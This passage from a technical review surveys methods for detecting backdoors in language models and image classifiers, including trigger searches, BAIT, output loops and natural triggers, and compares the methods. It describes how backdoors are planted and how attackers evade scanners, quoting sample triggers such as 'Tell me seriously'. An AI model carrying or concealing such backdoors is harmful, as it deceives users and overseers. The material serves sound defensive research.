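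Li and colleagues also excluded 3,088 strongly positive tokens and 3,028 strongly negative ones. They identified these tokens by using the original model, before fine-tuning, to rate each token by itself.

The researchers tested the search on ten copies of Flan-T5-small, a Google model with about 80 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Five copies had a backdoor that turned negative reviews positive when the prompt contained "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five. The researchers show three-token results for two of the models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. The detection statistics, when plotted, separated the backdoored cases from the rest, but the researchers had no further models on which to test a threshold.

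### A better penalty

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group, looks more closely at why the plain search fails. It ranked about 30,000 tokens by M alone in a backdoored Flan-T5-small. Many of the top tokens were words such as "Effective", "adept" and "proficient". The trigger word "seriously" ranked 830th, so a greedy search that keeps 20 tokens would have discarded it in the first round. By itself, the word left M at 0.80, although the complete phrase lowered M to −0.99.

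Excluding positive words wouldn't have solved this, because it would have removed the trigger too. The backdoored model gave the trigger word, "seriously", a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive on its own, which is above any sensible cut-off.

CSO-LLM therefore penalises the direction in which a candidate moves the activations. Write φ(x) for the activations at the last token of prompt x in one chosen layer. The penalty is

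C(z) = average of cos( φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) )

where x is a clean text from another class and x′ a clean text from the target class. The first difference is the shift that the candidate causes, and the second is the shift that would turn x into an ordinary member of the target class. "Magnificent" makes a negative review look more like a positive one, so its two shifts should point in similar directions. The planted phrase changes the answer by another route, and its cosines were mostly slightly negative.

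With this penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th. The weight λ was 50 in this example, so a difference of 0.04 in C counts as much as the whole range of M from −1 to 1, and the ranking depends mostly on the activations.

The tests used four models, from Flan-T5-small to Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The two tasks were classifying sentiment and sorting questions into seven topics. Each condition had ten backdoored models. With the trigger "Tell me seriously", the search recovered between 22 and 30 of the 30 trigger tokens (three in each of ten models), compared with between 0 and 15 using M alone. With the penalty, the search also found the correct target class in at least 6 of 10 backdoored models, and usually 9 or 10, while flagging at most 2 of 10 clean ones. Without the penalty, it flagged at least 8 of the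 clean models.

Some of these figures need checking because the paper prints the same row of recovery results for the search without a penalty in three experiments, which looks like a copying error. The broad gap between the two searches also appears in the other experiments.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. CSO-LLM still found "magnificent" in all ten models that used it as a trigger, but missed all ten whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent". That attack is less stealthy, though, because other positive words also worked as triggers in those models, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models poisoned with "Tell me seriously".

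### Which steps need the weights

Both searches look like score-access methods at first, because M needs only the probabilities of the possible answers. Their other steps ask for more:

| Step | What the inspector must have |
|---|---|
| Measure a candidate's effect (M) | Probabilities of the answers |
| Exclude obvious words (2025 version only) | Probabilities from the model before fine-tuning |
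| Compute the penalty (K or C) | Activations of an inner layer, so in practice the weights |
| Choose the layer and λ (CSO-LLM) | The weights, to fine-tune copies of the model |
| Search among token vectors instead of tokens (CSO-LLM variant) | Gradients as well as activations |

CSO-LLM uses reference models made from the suspect model to choose the layer and λ. The inspector fine-tunes ten copies of the suspect on clean data and ten on data with a known trigger, "nb cf", then picks the settings that best separate the two groups. If the suspect already had a backdoor, each model in the second group has two. The inspector therefore doesn't need to find a clean model for the task. If one were available, the inspector could use it instead of the suspect.

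The variant that searches among token vectors took 20 minutes on Qwen3-0.6B with one Nvidia A100, compared with 1,400 minutes for the token search. It detected backdoors nearly as well but didn't recover a phrase, because its vectors don't have to match real tokens.

### Backdoors that lengthen answers

A backdoor can also change how a model answers without changing the content. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, built one that makes summaries longer, which costs the user more when a provider charges by the token. They added the trigger and a long answer to 2% of the training examples that asked for a terse summary. The trigger made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. The summaries remained accurate, so apart from the higher cost, users would have little reason to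 complain.

The search is the same as in CSO-LLM, except that it replaces M with the average increase in output length, which anyone who can read the output can measure. The penalty again compares activations, this time with the shift from a terse request to a verbose one. The penalty is needed because words such as "Expanded" and "exhaustive" also lengthen the summaries of clean models.

The next table gives the number of tokens of "Tell me seriously" that the search recovered, out of 30 for each model and dataset:

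| Model | Legal cases, with penalty | Legal cases, length alone | News, with penalty | News, length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26 | 7 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 9 | 25 | 10 |
| Gemma3-1B | 25 | 19 | 25 | 11 |
| Gemma3-12B | 24 | 7 | 30 | 9 |

The 30 again counts tokens, three in each of ten models, rather than complete triggers, so a result of 24 could mean between four and eight complete phrases. Both versions of the search always found a one-token trigger. When the trigger was "Briefly" instead of "Tersely", the penalised search recovered 14 to 19 of 20 tokens and the other version recovered none. The researchers count "Briefly" as two tokens.

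The penalty helps detection mainly by reducing false alarms. The penalised search flagged at least 8 of 10 backdoored models in every test and up to 3 of 10 clean ones. Searching for length alone flagged all the backdoored models but also 7 to 10 of the 10 clean ones.

The recovered triggers were good enough to use in repairing the models. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on clean examples containing its recovered trigger, the real trigger lengthened summaries by at most 13.5%.

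The models in this study are generative, so a backdoor could have countless possible targets. But the inspector has a strong hint, because the search assumes that the backdoor affects output length, which leaves only two targets, longer or shorter. Across this study and the two earlier ones, the evidence for recovering triggers longer than two tokens comes from one research group and one phrase.

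### Letting a language model propose the trigger

A token search can't express a trigger such as "written in the style of the Bible". A language model can, because it can rewrite a text in a given style. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, use Llama-3.3-70B to propose triggers for a much smaller suspect, the text classifier BERT-base. The method has four steps:

1. Train the suspect on the poisoned dataset and look for examples on which its confidence changes most early in training. The most common label among them is taken as the target.
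2. Show Llama the training texts with that label and ask it to describe any odd pattern.
3. Have Llama add the pattern to texts with other labels, and report the suspect's loss for the target label back to it as a reward. Llama revises its instructions and tries again.
4. Retrain the suspect on texts that contain the proposed trigger but carry their correct labels.

Llama learns only from its prompt. It receives no gradient from the suspect model, and its weights don't change. In one example the trigger was the meaningless word "cf". Llama identified the word in the poisoned texts in the first round, and by the third it was inserting the word and changing the suspect model's answers.

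Across three datasets and four attacks, repair lowered the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%. For the style triggers, attack success rates after repair were between 11% and 25%.

BadLLM-TG solves an easier problem than the other methods in this section. Its user has the poisoned training set, and in the main tests one text in five contained the trigger, so Llama could find "cf" by reading them. The method also repairs a model that the user already suspects, rather than testing whether a model has a backdoor. Nobody has shown that Llama could find the trigger using only clean texts and the reward.

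### Recovering the target text

After their joint search failed, Shen and colleagues stopped looking for the trigger. Their scanner, BAIT, instead looks for the text the attacker wants the model to produce.

The method relies on how language models learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including the earlier part of their own answer. If the poisoned examples all end in "Click <malicious_url> for more information", the model learns that the trigger leads to "Click" and that "Click" leads to the rest. The second association partly holds even without the trigger.

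BAIT tests every token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of a planted text. It appends the token to about 20 clean prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. It then adds the most likely next token to every prompt and repeats the process, up to 20 tokens. If the first token begins a planted text, the model continues it the same way on every prompt, so the averaged probabilities are higher than for ordinary tokens, whose continuations vary by prompt. BAIT flags the model if the average probability along any sequence is above 0.9.

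Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average probability of the t-th target token, given the tokens before it. For a large vocabulary and a typical share of poisoned data it is close to

α^((t + 1)/m)

where m is the length of the target text and α the probability that the triggered model produces all of it. For α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound for the last token is 0.8^1.1, or about 0.78.

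The proof assumes that the target text hardly ever appears in clean training data. That is reasonable for a whole sentence but much less so for its first word. One target text began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probabilities over 20 prompts were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", and a search that always took the more likely token produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. When the choice of token is moderately uncertain, BAIT therefore also checks how probable the next token would be after each candidate. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17.

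BAIT needs only the probabilities of output tokens, which is score access, and not weights, gradients or activations. A partial list of probabilities is enough. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to backdoor three models, then scanned them through the company's interface, which returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the planted texts exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" Three clean models fine-tuned in the same way scored well below the threshold.

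On open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98. On 20 larger models, including two 70-billion-parameter models from the Llama family, it separated backdoored from clean models perfectly, taking 53 to 95 minutes per model. Scan time depends heavily on vocabulary size because BAIT tries every possible first token. Scanning LLaMA2-7B took about five minutes, while scanning Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary is eight times as large, took 40.

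An attacker who knows the method can scatter pieces of the target text through ordinary answers, so that "Click" no longer predicts what follows. This lowered the score below the threshold only when the attacker altered 40% of the training data. At that level, the model's performance on clean prompts had dropped by a third, and 9% of prompts produced the target text without a trigger.

The more serious limit is that BAIT's main tests used one fixed target text per model. BAIT would have little to find if a backdoor lengthened summaries, which has no fixed target text, or changed a one-word label, which has no second word to predict. It also doesn't identify the trigger, so an inspector who wants to filter prompts wouldn't know what to look for.

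### Feeding outputs back as inputs

Even BAIT's averages cannot be computed if a service returns only text. For this setting, Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a loop that starts with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke" and sends each answer back as the next prompt in a new conversation, for up to ten steps. A keyword check looks for malicious output. The loop searches by generating text, without gradients or anything else to steer it towards a trigger.

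The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on examples from eleven kinds of attack. A request such as "show my login credentials" made the model output the name of an attack. They then ran the loop from 20 starting prompts on each fine-tuned model and its clean original.

The loop exposed five of the six backdoored models. Only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded (19.2%), but one success is enough to flag a model. Sending the same prompt ten times instead worked for only one of the 120 combinations. Gemma-3, with 12 billion parameters, never produced a malicious answer. The clean version of Llama-3.2 caused two false alarms, one because it mentioned surveillance cameras in an answer about image recognition. The backdoored version caused only one alarm.

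Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms. Hasan and Hossain found that limit from the same results, so it needs to be tested on new models.

The loop may work less well at realistic poisoning rates. When a model reads its own answer as a prompt, it tends to write what a user would say next. In the training data, 80% of user messages were triggers, so the models often wrote a trigger and then responded to it. One chain began with a question about Python and reached "i need the database credentials with full access" one step before the malicious answer. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1% to 3% but did not test them. The real rate could be lower still, since *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) cites evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to backdoor even large models.

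*ICLScan* is another test for models that the inspector can only query. As Hasan and Hossain describe it, the inspector puts worked examples in the prompt, a few of which demonstrate a new trigger. A backdoored model learns the new trigger far more readily than a clean model does. The test needs only 10 to 20 queries, but the inspector has to know what kind of target to look for.

### Is the search computationally feasible?

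Exhaustive search for triggers in large language models is computationally infeasible, but that does not mean all backdoor detection is. In the response-length study, scoring all of the roughly 41,000 English tokens on Qwen3-0.6B took at least seven minutes on one A100. At that speed, trying every three-token phrase would take about 22,000 years.

The greedy search needs the equivalent of 51 such scans to reach three tokens, which takes between 6 and 17 hours depending on the model. Choosing the settings takes another 210 scans, bringing the total to between 30 and 87 hours, though the work can be split across ten cards. BAIT needs much less computation. The evaluation in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* includes BAIT's scans of OpenAI's models. BAIT had an AUROC of 1.00 on 12 language models from the programme's competition.

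The greedy searches found triggers of one to three tokens in classifiers of up to 4 billion parameters and summarisers of up to 12 billion. BAIT recovered target texts of up to 20 words, but no triggers, in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Computing time alone wouldn't limit the greedy search to three-token triggers. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the trigger's length, so a ten-token trigger would take about 541 scans, or between 63 and 180 hours on one card. The search also needs part of the trigger to stand out already, as "seriously" did once the penalty was in place, and this requirement is harder to meet. Attackers can train the model to prevent it. The composite backdoors in BAIT's tests use two phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message, and include training examples that teach the model to ignore either phrase by itself. A search that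 builds a trigger one token at a time may then show no progress until it has nearly all of both phrases. None of the three greedy-search studies tested such a backdoor.

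## False alarms and missed backdoors

A trigger search can miss a planted trigger. For example, a token-by-token search may miss a trigger that is split into two phrases. A search can also raise a false alarm by finding a working trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with.

### Triggers that nobody planted

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 ordinary models and searched them for the kinds of trigger that attackers plant. They found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. On the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24 and the best existing scanner found 65, all of them patches.

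One natural trigger was a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, which covers 0.9% of an ImageNet picture. It made a standard classifier from PyTorch's website give the target label to 93.82% of 50,000 test images. An attacker's patch in another ImageNet model was larger, covering 4.6% of the picture, so a small trigger is not a reliable sign of tampering.

The form of the trigger may be more informative. Tao and colleagues searched 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for triggers no larger than the planted ones, trying five or six target labels per model. These are the highest success rates in each model, averaged over the 20 models:

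| Form of trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of an image from another class | 99.95% |
| Faint noise generated for each image | 95.5% |
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Blended pattern | 86.4% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Warp | 31.5% |

The first row provides little evidence about hidden weaknesses, because replacing half of a photograph would confuse almost any classifier. The last row is more useful. DeBackdoor's best warps for clean CIFAR-10 models also scored only about 29%, so a warp that works nearly every time is stronger evidence of tampering than a patch that works as often.

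Natural triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models, and most of these triggers also succeeded more than 70% of the time on models with other architectures. An inspector with an independently trained model could therefore try a recovered trigger on it, and if the trigger works there too, it is probably natural. The evidence for this check is limited, though, because optimising a trigger on three models at once makes it more likely to work on a fourth.

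Text classifiers have natural triggers too. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed one clean model's classification of about 90% of film reviews from positive to negative. All 14 language models in the study had a natural trigger of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time. A person listing words to exclude from a search is unlikely to think of "tomatoes", which is a reason to have a model rate each word, as Li and colleagues did.

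### Clean models that detectors flagged

Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector in each of 12 rounds of their programme's competitions and listed the clean models that at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged as backdoored. The list contains 126 of 1,730 clean models (7%), and the share per round ranged from 1% to 14%. Some of the detectors analysed weights instead of searching for triggers, so a model on the list might not have a natural trigger.

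The researchers compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models to see what the candidates had in common. They found no pattern that held in every round. In one round of image classifiers, the candidates stood out only for stronger adversarial training. In a round of text classifiers, half of the 36 candidates had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use.

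The result for adversarial training is puzzling because Reese and colleagues also report that natural triggers are common in models without it. Some of the candidates may therefore have caused detector errors for another reason.

In a second experiment, the researchers searched directly for natural triggers in clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from the last image-classification round. They optimised patches to cause a consistent misclassification, placing them on the sign or in the top right corner of the picture. They used three patch sizes and five random starting points per model.

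The largest corner patches, 48 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image, nearly always succeeded, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Corner patches 16 pixels wide typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Clean and backdoored models responded similarly to most patches.

The most important comparison is with small patches on the sign itself, which resemble the planted triggers. Some of these patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, but only in backdoored models, and many relied on the attacker's shortcut. When the images came from a class the attacker had targeted, 73% of the patches led to the attacker's chosen label. After the researchers set aside patches that overlapped with a planted trigger in this way, none of the rest succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

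Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers did not distort the competition's results. But an 80% success rate does not reliably separate natural triggers from real ones in other models, since the small natural patch for ImageNet reached 93.82%. The traffic-sign models had received adversarial training, which may have made them harder to fool. In object detectors, which locate several things in one picture, the success rates of natural and real triggers overlap. Natural patches can succeed more than 50% of the time, while searches for real triggers often recover versions that succeed only 50–70% of the time.

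A pixel search can't find every natural weakness. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that associates playing fields with schools and might therefore mistake a military base with a football pitch for a school. To look for such shortcuts, they compare a model's error rate on images of one class with and without some feature:

score = (p − p′) ÷ √( p\*(1 − p\*) · (1/n + 1/n′) )

Here p and p′ are the error rates of the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of images in them, and p\* is the error rate for both groups combined. In a satellite-image classifier, the error rate for military facilities differed by 14.3 standard errors between images taken from 8 to 9 o'clock and all others. For this calculation, the researchers assume that time, place and cloud cover are independent, which they call a strong assumption. They have not yet tested whether models with high scores cause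 more false alarms.

For large language models, the equivalent evidence is missing. The final report has a chapter called "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", but its experiments measure how strongly models attend to planted triggers, not how often clean models have natural ones. In one experiment, the researchers compared a clean copy of Google's Gemma-2 with copies backdoored with the words "thick" and "seriously", using five prompts for each word. Each trigger received more attention in the model trained to respond to it.

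### Patches that redraw a digit

DeBackdoor's clearest false alarms came on handwritten digits. Popovic and colleagues tested it on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. It separated clean from patch-backdoored models perfectly (AUROC 1.0) on three other image datasets, but its AUROC was only 0.9 on digits.

The competition's patches could be up to 10 by 10 pixels, or 13% of a 28-by-28 digit image. A patch that size in the middle of the image can make the digit look like a different one. The patches recovered from clean models did cluster in the centre, where the digit is.

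DeBackdoor identified the correct target label for 94.4% of the backdoored digit models, and all its wrong answers were the digit 8. Other digits are easy to alter so that they share the features of an 8. The searches on clean models also favoured one class in each of two other datasets: class 75 of 100 in CIFAR-100 and class 11 of 43 in the traffic-sign dataset. An alarm for one of these classes is therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor than an alarm for another class. Limiting the search to smaller patches would prevent many of these errors, but might miss a backdoor that uses a large patch.

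### Is a natural trigger a false alarm?

Whether a natural trigger, which nobody planted, counts as a false alarm depends on what the inspector wants to know. If the aim is to find tampering, it is a false alarm. For example, a buyer would be wrong to accuse a vendor of sabotage because the word "tomatoes" flips the model's classification of film reviews.

False alarms can easily outnumber correct ones when few models have backdoors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have backdoors, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of clean models. It raises nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct.

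Ex-Ray, a method from Reese and colleagues, tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a recovered trigger makes a model classify cats as dogs. Ex-Ray searches for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between cat and dog images, also swap the predictions. It then does the same for cat images with and without the trigger. If the two sets overlap substantially, the trigger probably works by resembling a dog, so Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, but it requires access to the model's activations.

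A natural trigger is not a false alarm if the aim is to find models that someone could exploit. Tao and colleagues argue that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker with a copy of the model and a few images can find and use them. Unlike someone who planted a trigger, however, this attacker must first find one.

On this view, the inspector can't reject every model with a natural trigger, because all 56 models in the study by Tao and colleagues had at least one. It makes more sense to judge how small and reliable the trigger is, or to repair the model. When Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model on images containing the patches their search found, the success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%.

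A planted trigger can also be harmless. Some developers add one as a watermark so they can later prove that a model is theirs. Popovic and colleagues acknowledge that DeBackdoor may flag these models, and they let the inspector decide whether the trigger matters.

### When every label has a small trigger

The outlier test in Neural Cleanse works only if one label stands out, but an all-to-all backdoor gives every label a small trigger. For example, if an inspector of a ten-class model searches for each label's trigger using images from the class that the attacker linked to that label, the masks might measure 14, 15, 15, 16, 16, 16, 17, 17, 18 and 18 pixels, and no label would stand out.

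1. The median is 16.
2. The median distance from it is 1, which the scaling factor turns into about 1.5.
3. The smallest mask lies 2 pixels below the median, so its index is about 1.3.

The cut-off is 2, so the model passes. If every mask were six times as large, as might happen in a clean model, the index would be the same, because the test compares the labels with one another regardless of how small the triggers are overall.

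The test can still work when there are a few target labels. With four masks of 20 pixels and six between 90 and 115, the smallest still has an index of about 2.4. With five masks of 20 pixels and five between 95 and 115, the median falls between the two groups and the index drops to 0.7. The limit can be lower in practice; AEVA, for example, fails with three target labels. BPROM also performs poorly on all-to-all backdoors, although it doesn't compare trigger sizes.

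DeBackdoor avoids the problem by evaluating each trigger separately and searching one source class at a time. A complete all-to-all backdoor can be found from any source class, so a ten-class model needs only nine searches.

### When only one class is affected

A search that uses images from all classes at once can miss a source-specific backdoor. Suppose a sticker turns stop signs into speed-limit signs and does nothing to other signs. The inspector has 100 images from each of the nine classes other than "speed limit", or 900 images. The sticker converts only the 100 stop signs, or 11% of them.

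Neural Cleanse requires a success rate of 99%, so its patch must also convert the other 800 images, and the backdoor does not help with those. The patch for "speed limit" therefore ends up about as large as the patches for other labels. The loss also does little to guide the search toward the sticker. If the sticker raises the probability of "speed limit" from 0.001 to 0.99 on stop signs alone, the average cross-entropy falls only from 6.9 to 6.1, whereas with an all-to-one backdoor it would fall to 0.01.

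Popovic and colleagues compared detection rates for the two kinds of backdoor, taking most of the figures for other methods from an earlier study. These are the shares of models with patch backdoors that each method detected:

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse, all-to-one | Neural Cleanse, source-specific | DeBackdoor, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 7% | 88% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 21% | 100% |
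| ImageNet subset | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 83% | 23% | 100% |

The inspector can again fix this by searching one source class at a time, but now has to try every pair of source and target, or 1,806 pairs of traffic signs. DeBackdoor's patch search takes about a minute per label on a traffic-sign model, so the scan would grow from 43 minutes to 30 hours if each pair took as long. The number of queries would rise from about 14 million to 578 million, and the cost from about $14,000 to $578,000 at the earlier rate of a dollar per thousand queries.

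More searches also mean more false alarms. The outlier test flags about 2.3% of clean cases by chance, so it would flag about 41 of 1,806 clean pairs, compared with one of 43 labels.

Scanning time became a practical problem in the competitions that Reese and colleagues ran. In one round, teams had ten minutes to scan each object detector, while existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, which was designed for object detectors, first picks out the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack and searches only those. It finishes in a few hundred seconds.

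K-Arm instead saves time by working on one label at a time. It chooses the next label partly at random, favouring those whose triggers are already small or shrinking quickly. This reduces scanning time by 62–99%. In one competition model, the target label's trigger remained larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. A scan that kept only the most promising labels after the first round would have missed it.

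### Triggers that work only some of the time

Most tests use triggers that succeed at least 95% of the time, but an attacker may not need such reliability. A trigger that works one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Such a trigger may also require fewer poisoned training examples.

DeBackdoor's 95% threshold excludes unreliable triggers unless the search happens to find a more effective version. Reese and colleagues tested whether other detectors also miss them, using models that the competition organisers had left out because their triggers were too unreliable.

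The first test covered models that answer questions about a text. The competition required an F1 score of at least 0.75 on triggered inputs, while most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers ran every detector the teams had submitted by March 2024. The median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05, so unreliable triggers were almost as detectable as reliable ones.

The second test used 12 large language models whose triggers each worked less than 95% of the time. The four best detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 on the original competition models, but their results on these 12 varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. The sample is small, and the tests don't separate trigger search from other kinds of detection.

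A search can sometimes recover an unreliable trigger in a form that people recognise. In another competition, teams tried to reveal the triggers in an image classifier that they knew had several backdoors. One team within the programme used gradients to learn a patch, then used an image generator to make it look more natural. The organisers asked 100 people to identify each recovered trigger from eight options. 85% of them identified the fork, which worked as a trigger only 31% of the time, but only 3% identified the apple, which worked 39% of the time. A trigger's success rate alone therefore doesn't determine how easy it is to recover.

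### What a clean result means

A clean result means that the inspector found no trigger in the space searched, within the budget used. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that a search for patches barely tests for warps. Similarly, a search over all classes at once barely tests for source-specific backdoors.

If 10,000 candidates drawn independently at random all fail and the inspector's measurements are reliable, Hwang and Seok's formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of all candidates work. The model could still have a backdoor, because an attacker needs only one working sticker among the roughly 55 million black-and-white ones counted earlier. Guided searches such as DeBackdoor's usually do better than random draws, but the formula doesn't apply to them because their steps aren't independent.

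Attackers can also design backdoors to resist trigger search, and cryptographic results show that no efficient inspector can detect some of them.

A clean result should therefore reassure a buyer more about backdoors the search is good at finding. Suppose the buyer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a CIFAR-10 model has a patch backdoor, and Neural Cleanse finds nothing. Given the detection rates above, that chance falls to about 1% if the only possible backdoor is all-to-one, but only to 9.8% if it is source-specific.

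## What each method requires and how well it performs

The table below compares the main methods by what an inspector needs to use them. The gradients column refers only to the suspect model.

| Method | What is learned | Output used | Gradients | Clean samples | Reference models | Assumed trigger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Mask and pattern per label | Probabilities | Yes | Yes | No | Small fixed patch | One search per label |
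| UNICORN | Transformation, mask and pattern per label | Probabilities, activations | Yes | Ten per class | No | Small change in some learned representation | One longer search per label |
| BTI-DBF | Feature mask and image generator | Probabilities, activations | Yes | 1–5% of training data | No | Leaves separable features | One search per model |
| DeepInspect | Trigger generator | Probabilities | Yes | No | No | Small added change | Training the generator |
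| B3D | Mask and pattern per label | Probabilities | No | Yes, or synthetic | No | Small fixed patch | Millions of queries |
| DeBackdoor | Settings of a template | Probabilities | No | About 32 | No | Fits a supplied template | 320,000 queries per label for patches |
| AEVA | One perturbation per image and label | Label | No | 40 per class | No | Small patch | 720,000 queries per step for ten classes |
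| Universal Litmus Patterns | Fixed test images and a classifier | Raw scores | No | To train reference models | 1,000–2,000 | Resembles the reference triggers | Training reference models |
| MNTD | Fixed test inputs and a classifier | Scores | No | To train reference models | Up to 4,096 | Resembles the sampled triggers | Training reference models |
| BPROM | Frame around an image | Probabilities | No | 100–1,000 | About 20 | Sends all classes to one label | A prompt search per model |
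| CSO-LLM | Trigger phrase | Probabilities, activations | Only in the faster variant | Yes | 20 copies of the suspect | Short phrase | Tens of GPU hours |
| BAIT | Target text, not the trigger | Token probabilities | No | About 20 prompts | No | Any, if the target text is fixed | A test of every token |

Two of the papers include their own comparison tables, which mostly agree with the one here. Dong and colleagues compare methods by whether they need the model's internals, the poisoned training data or clean images. The version of B3D that makes its own images needs none of these. Popovic and colleagues compare methods by whether they work before deployment, with little data, on a single model and without access to its internals. DeBackdoor, B3D and AEVA meet all four conditions.

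Each group's choice of columns favours its own methods. Neither table counts queries or lists what a method assumes about the trigger, so DeBackdoor's reliance on templates doesn't appear as a limitation. The tables also don't distinguish scores from labels, so they omit AEVA's advantage of working with labels alone.

Popovic and colleagues also seem to apply their data condition unevenly. They count MNTD as failing it, although MNTD's reference models for CIFAR-10 used only 1,000 training images, and B3D as meeting it, although Dong and colleagues gave B3D all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. B3D may not need that many, since it used only 500 images on the ImageNet subset.

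### Exchanging one resource for another

Methods that do without one resource usually need more of another. To check a ten-class model, MNTD sends it ten queries but first needs thousands of reference models. DeBackdoor needs no reference models but sends 3.2 million queries when it searches for patches.

Whether DeBackdoor or MNTD is cheaper depends on the size of the network. At the earlier rate of a dollar per thousand queries, DeBackdoor's search would cost $3,200. Training MNTD's 4,096 reference models for handwritten digits took about 14 hours on one graphics card, which would almost certainly cost less. If the network were large enough that each reference model took an hour to train, MNTD would be cheaper for a single check only if the card cost less than 78 cents an hour.

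Prior knowledge of the attack can replace almost any other resource. DeBackdoor needs a tenth as many steps to find a warp as to find a patch because its template already describes how the attacker makes warps. BAIT needs no gradients, reference models or knowledge of the trigger, but it assumes that the backdoor produces a fixed text. A method that needs little else may therefore rely on a strong assumption about the attack, and it fails without warning if that assumption is wrong.

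### What an inspector loses without gradients

In principle, extra access can't hurt, and Popovic and colleagues call access to a model's internals "fundamentally helpful". Neither point establishes how much accuracy existing methods lose without that access.

The cleanest evidence on the effect of lacking gradients comes from comparing B3D, which works without them, with Neural Cleanse, which uses them to minimise the same objective. Dong and colleagues tested both on the same models and found similar overall accuracy. Without gradients, however, B3D recovered larger masks for the true target label. On CIFAR-10, they were on average 39% to 56% larger than those of Neural Cleanse, depending on the size of the planted trigger. This did little harm to detection, which depends on how the mask size for one label compares with those for the others.

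B3D also identified the target less precisely than Neural Cleanse. On 150 backdoored VGG-16 models trained on CIFAR-10, B3D flagged only the true target label in 113 cases, compared with 131 for Neural Cleanse.

Comparisons between methods with different objectives are harder to interpret. Popovic and colleagues compared DeBackdoor with FreeEagle, which examines a model's internal representations and needs no clean images. Across 24 combinations of dataset, trigger and label strategy, DeBackdoor detected a larger share of backdoored models in 20, the same share in one, and a smaller share in three, all involving traffic signs.

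The data-free detector of Ren Wang and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.99 in its original tests. In the same comparison, it detected none of the CIFAR-10 models with all-to-one patches but 76% of those trained on a subset of ImageNet. Its access to the model was the same in every case, so the choice of test models can matter more than the difference between gradient access and score access.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

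A shared set of test models reduces this uncertainty. The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, provided one for image classifiers. Under its rules, published as *Tracks*, entrants in the detection contest received 1,000 labelled networks to build a detector and could not train more. Another 1,000 networks were used for validation and 1,000 for the final test, with half of each set backdoored. Entrants could submit predictions for the test set only five times.

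The networks classified handwritten digits, traffic signs and images from the two CIFAR datasets. The triggers were either patches or patterns blended over the whole image. Popovic and colleagues explain that the backdoored models started from the weights of clean ones and were trained with extra penalties that kept the two groups statistically similar. Ordinary poisoned models aren't trained this way, so the contest was a hard test for detectors that look for side effects of poisoning.

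Popovic and colleagues later ran DeBackdoor on what they describe as 2,000 of the contest's models. They report that it beat all 39 entries across three tasks: detecting backdoors, identifying the target label and reconstructing the trigger. It also beat Neural Cleanse, MNTD, ABS, AEVA and B3D. The best contest entry was a classifier trained on the weights of 1,000 clean and backdoored models, so its builders had access to model internals and labelled examples of the attack.

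*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* describes a detector of this kind that selects the 1,000 weights most closely associated with backdoors and fits a linear classifier to them. Networks trained from scratch, as in this contest, can store the same feature in different neurons, so a weight's position means little. Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes this variation. The detector still needs many reference models with the same architecture as the suspect model.

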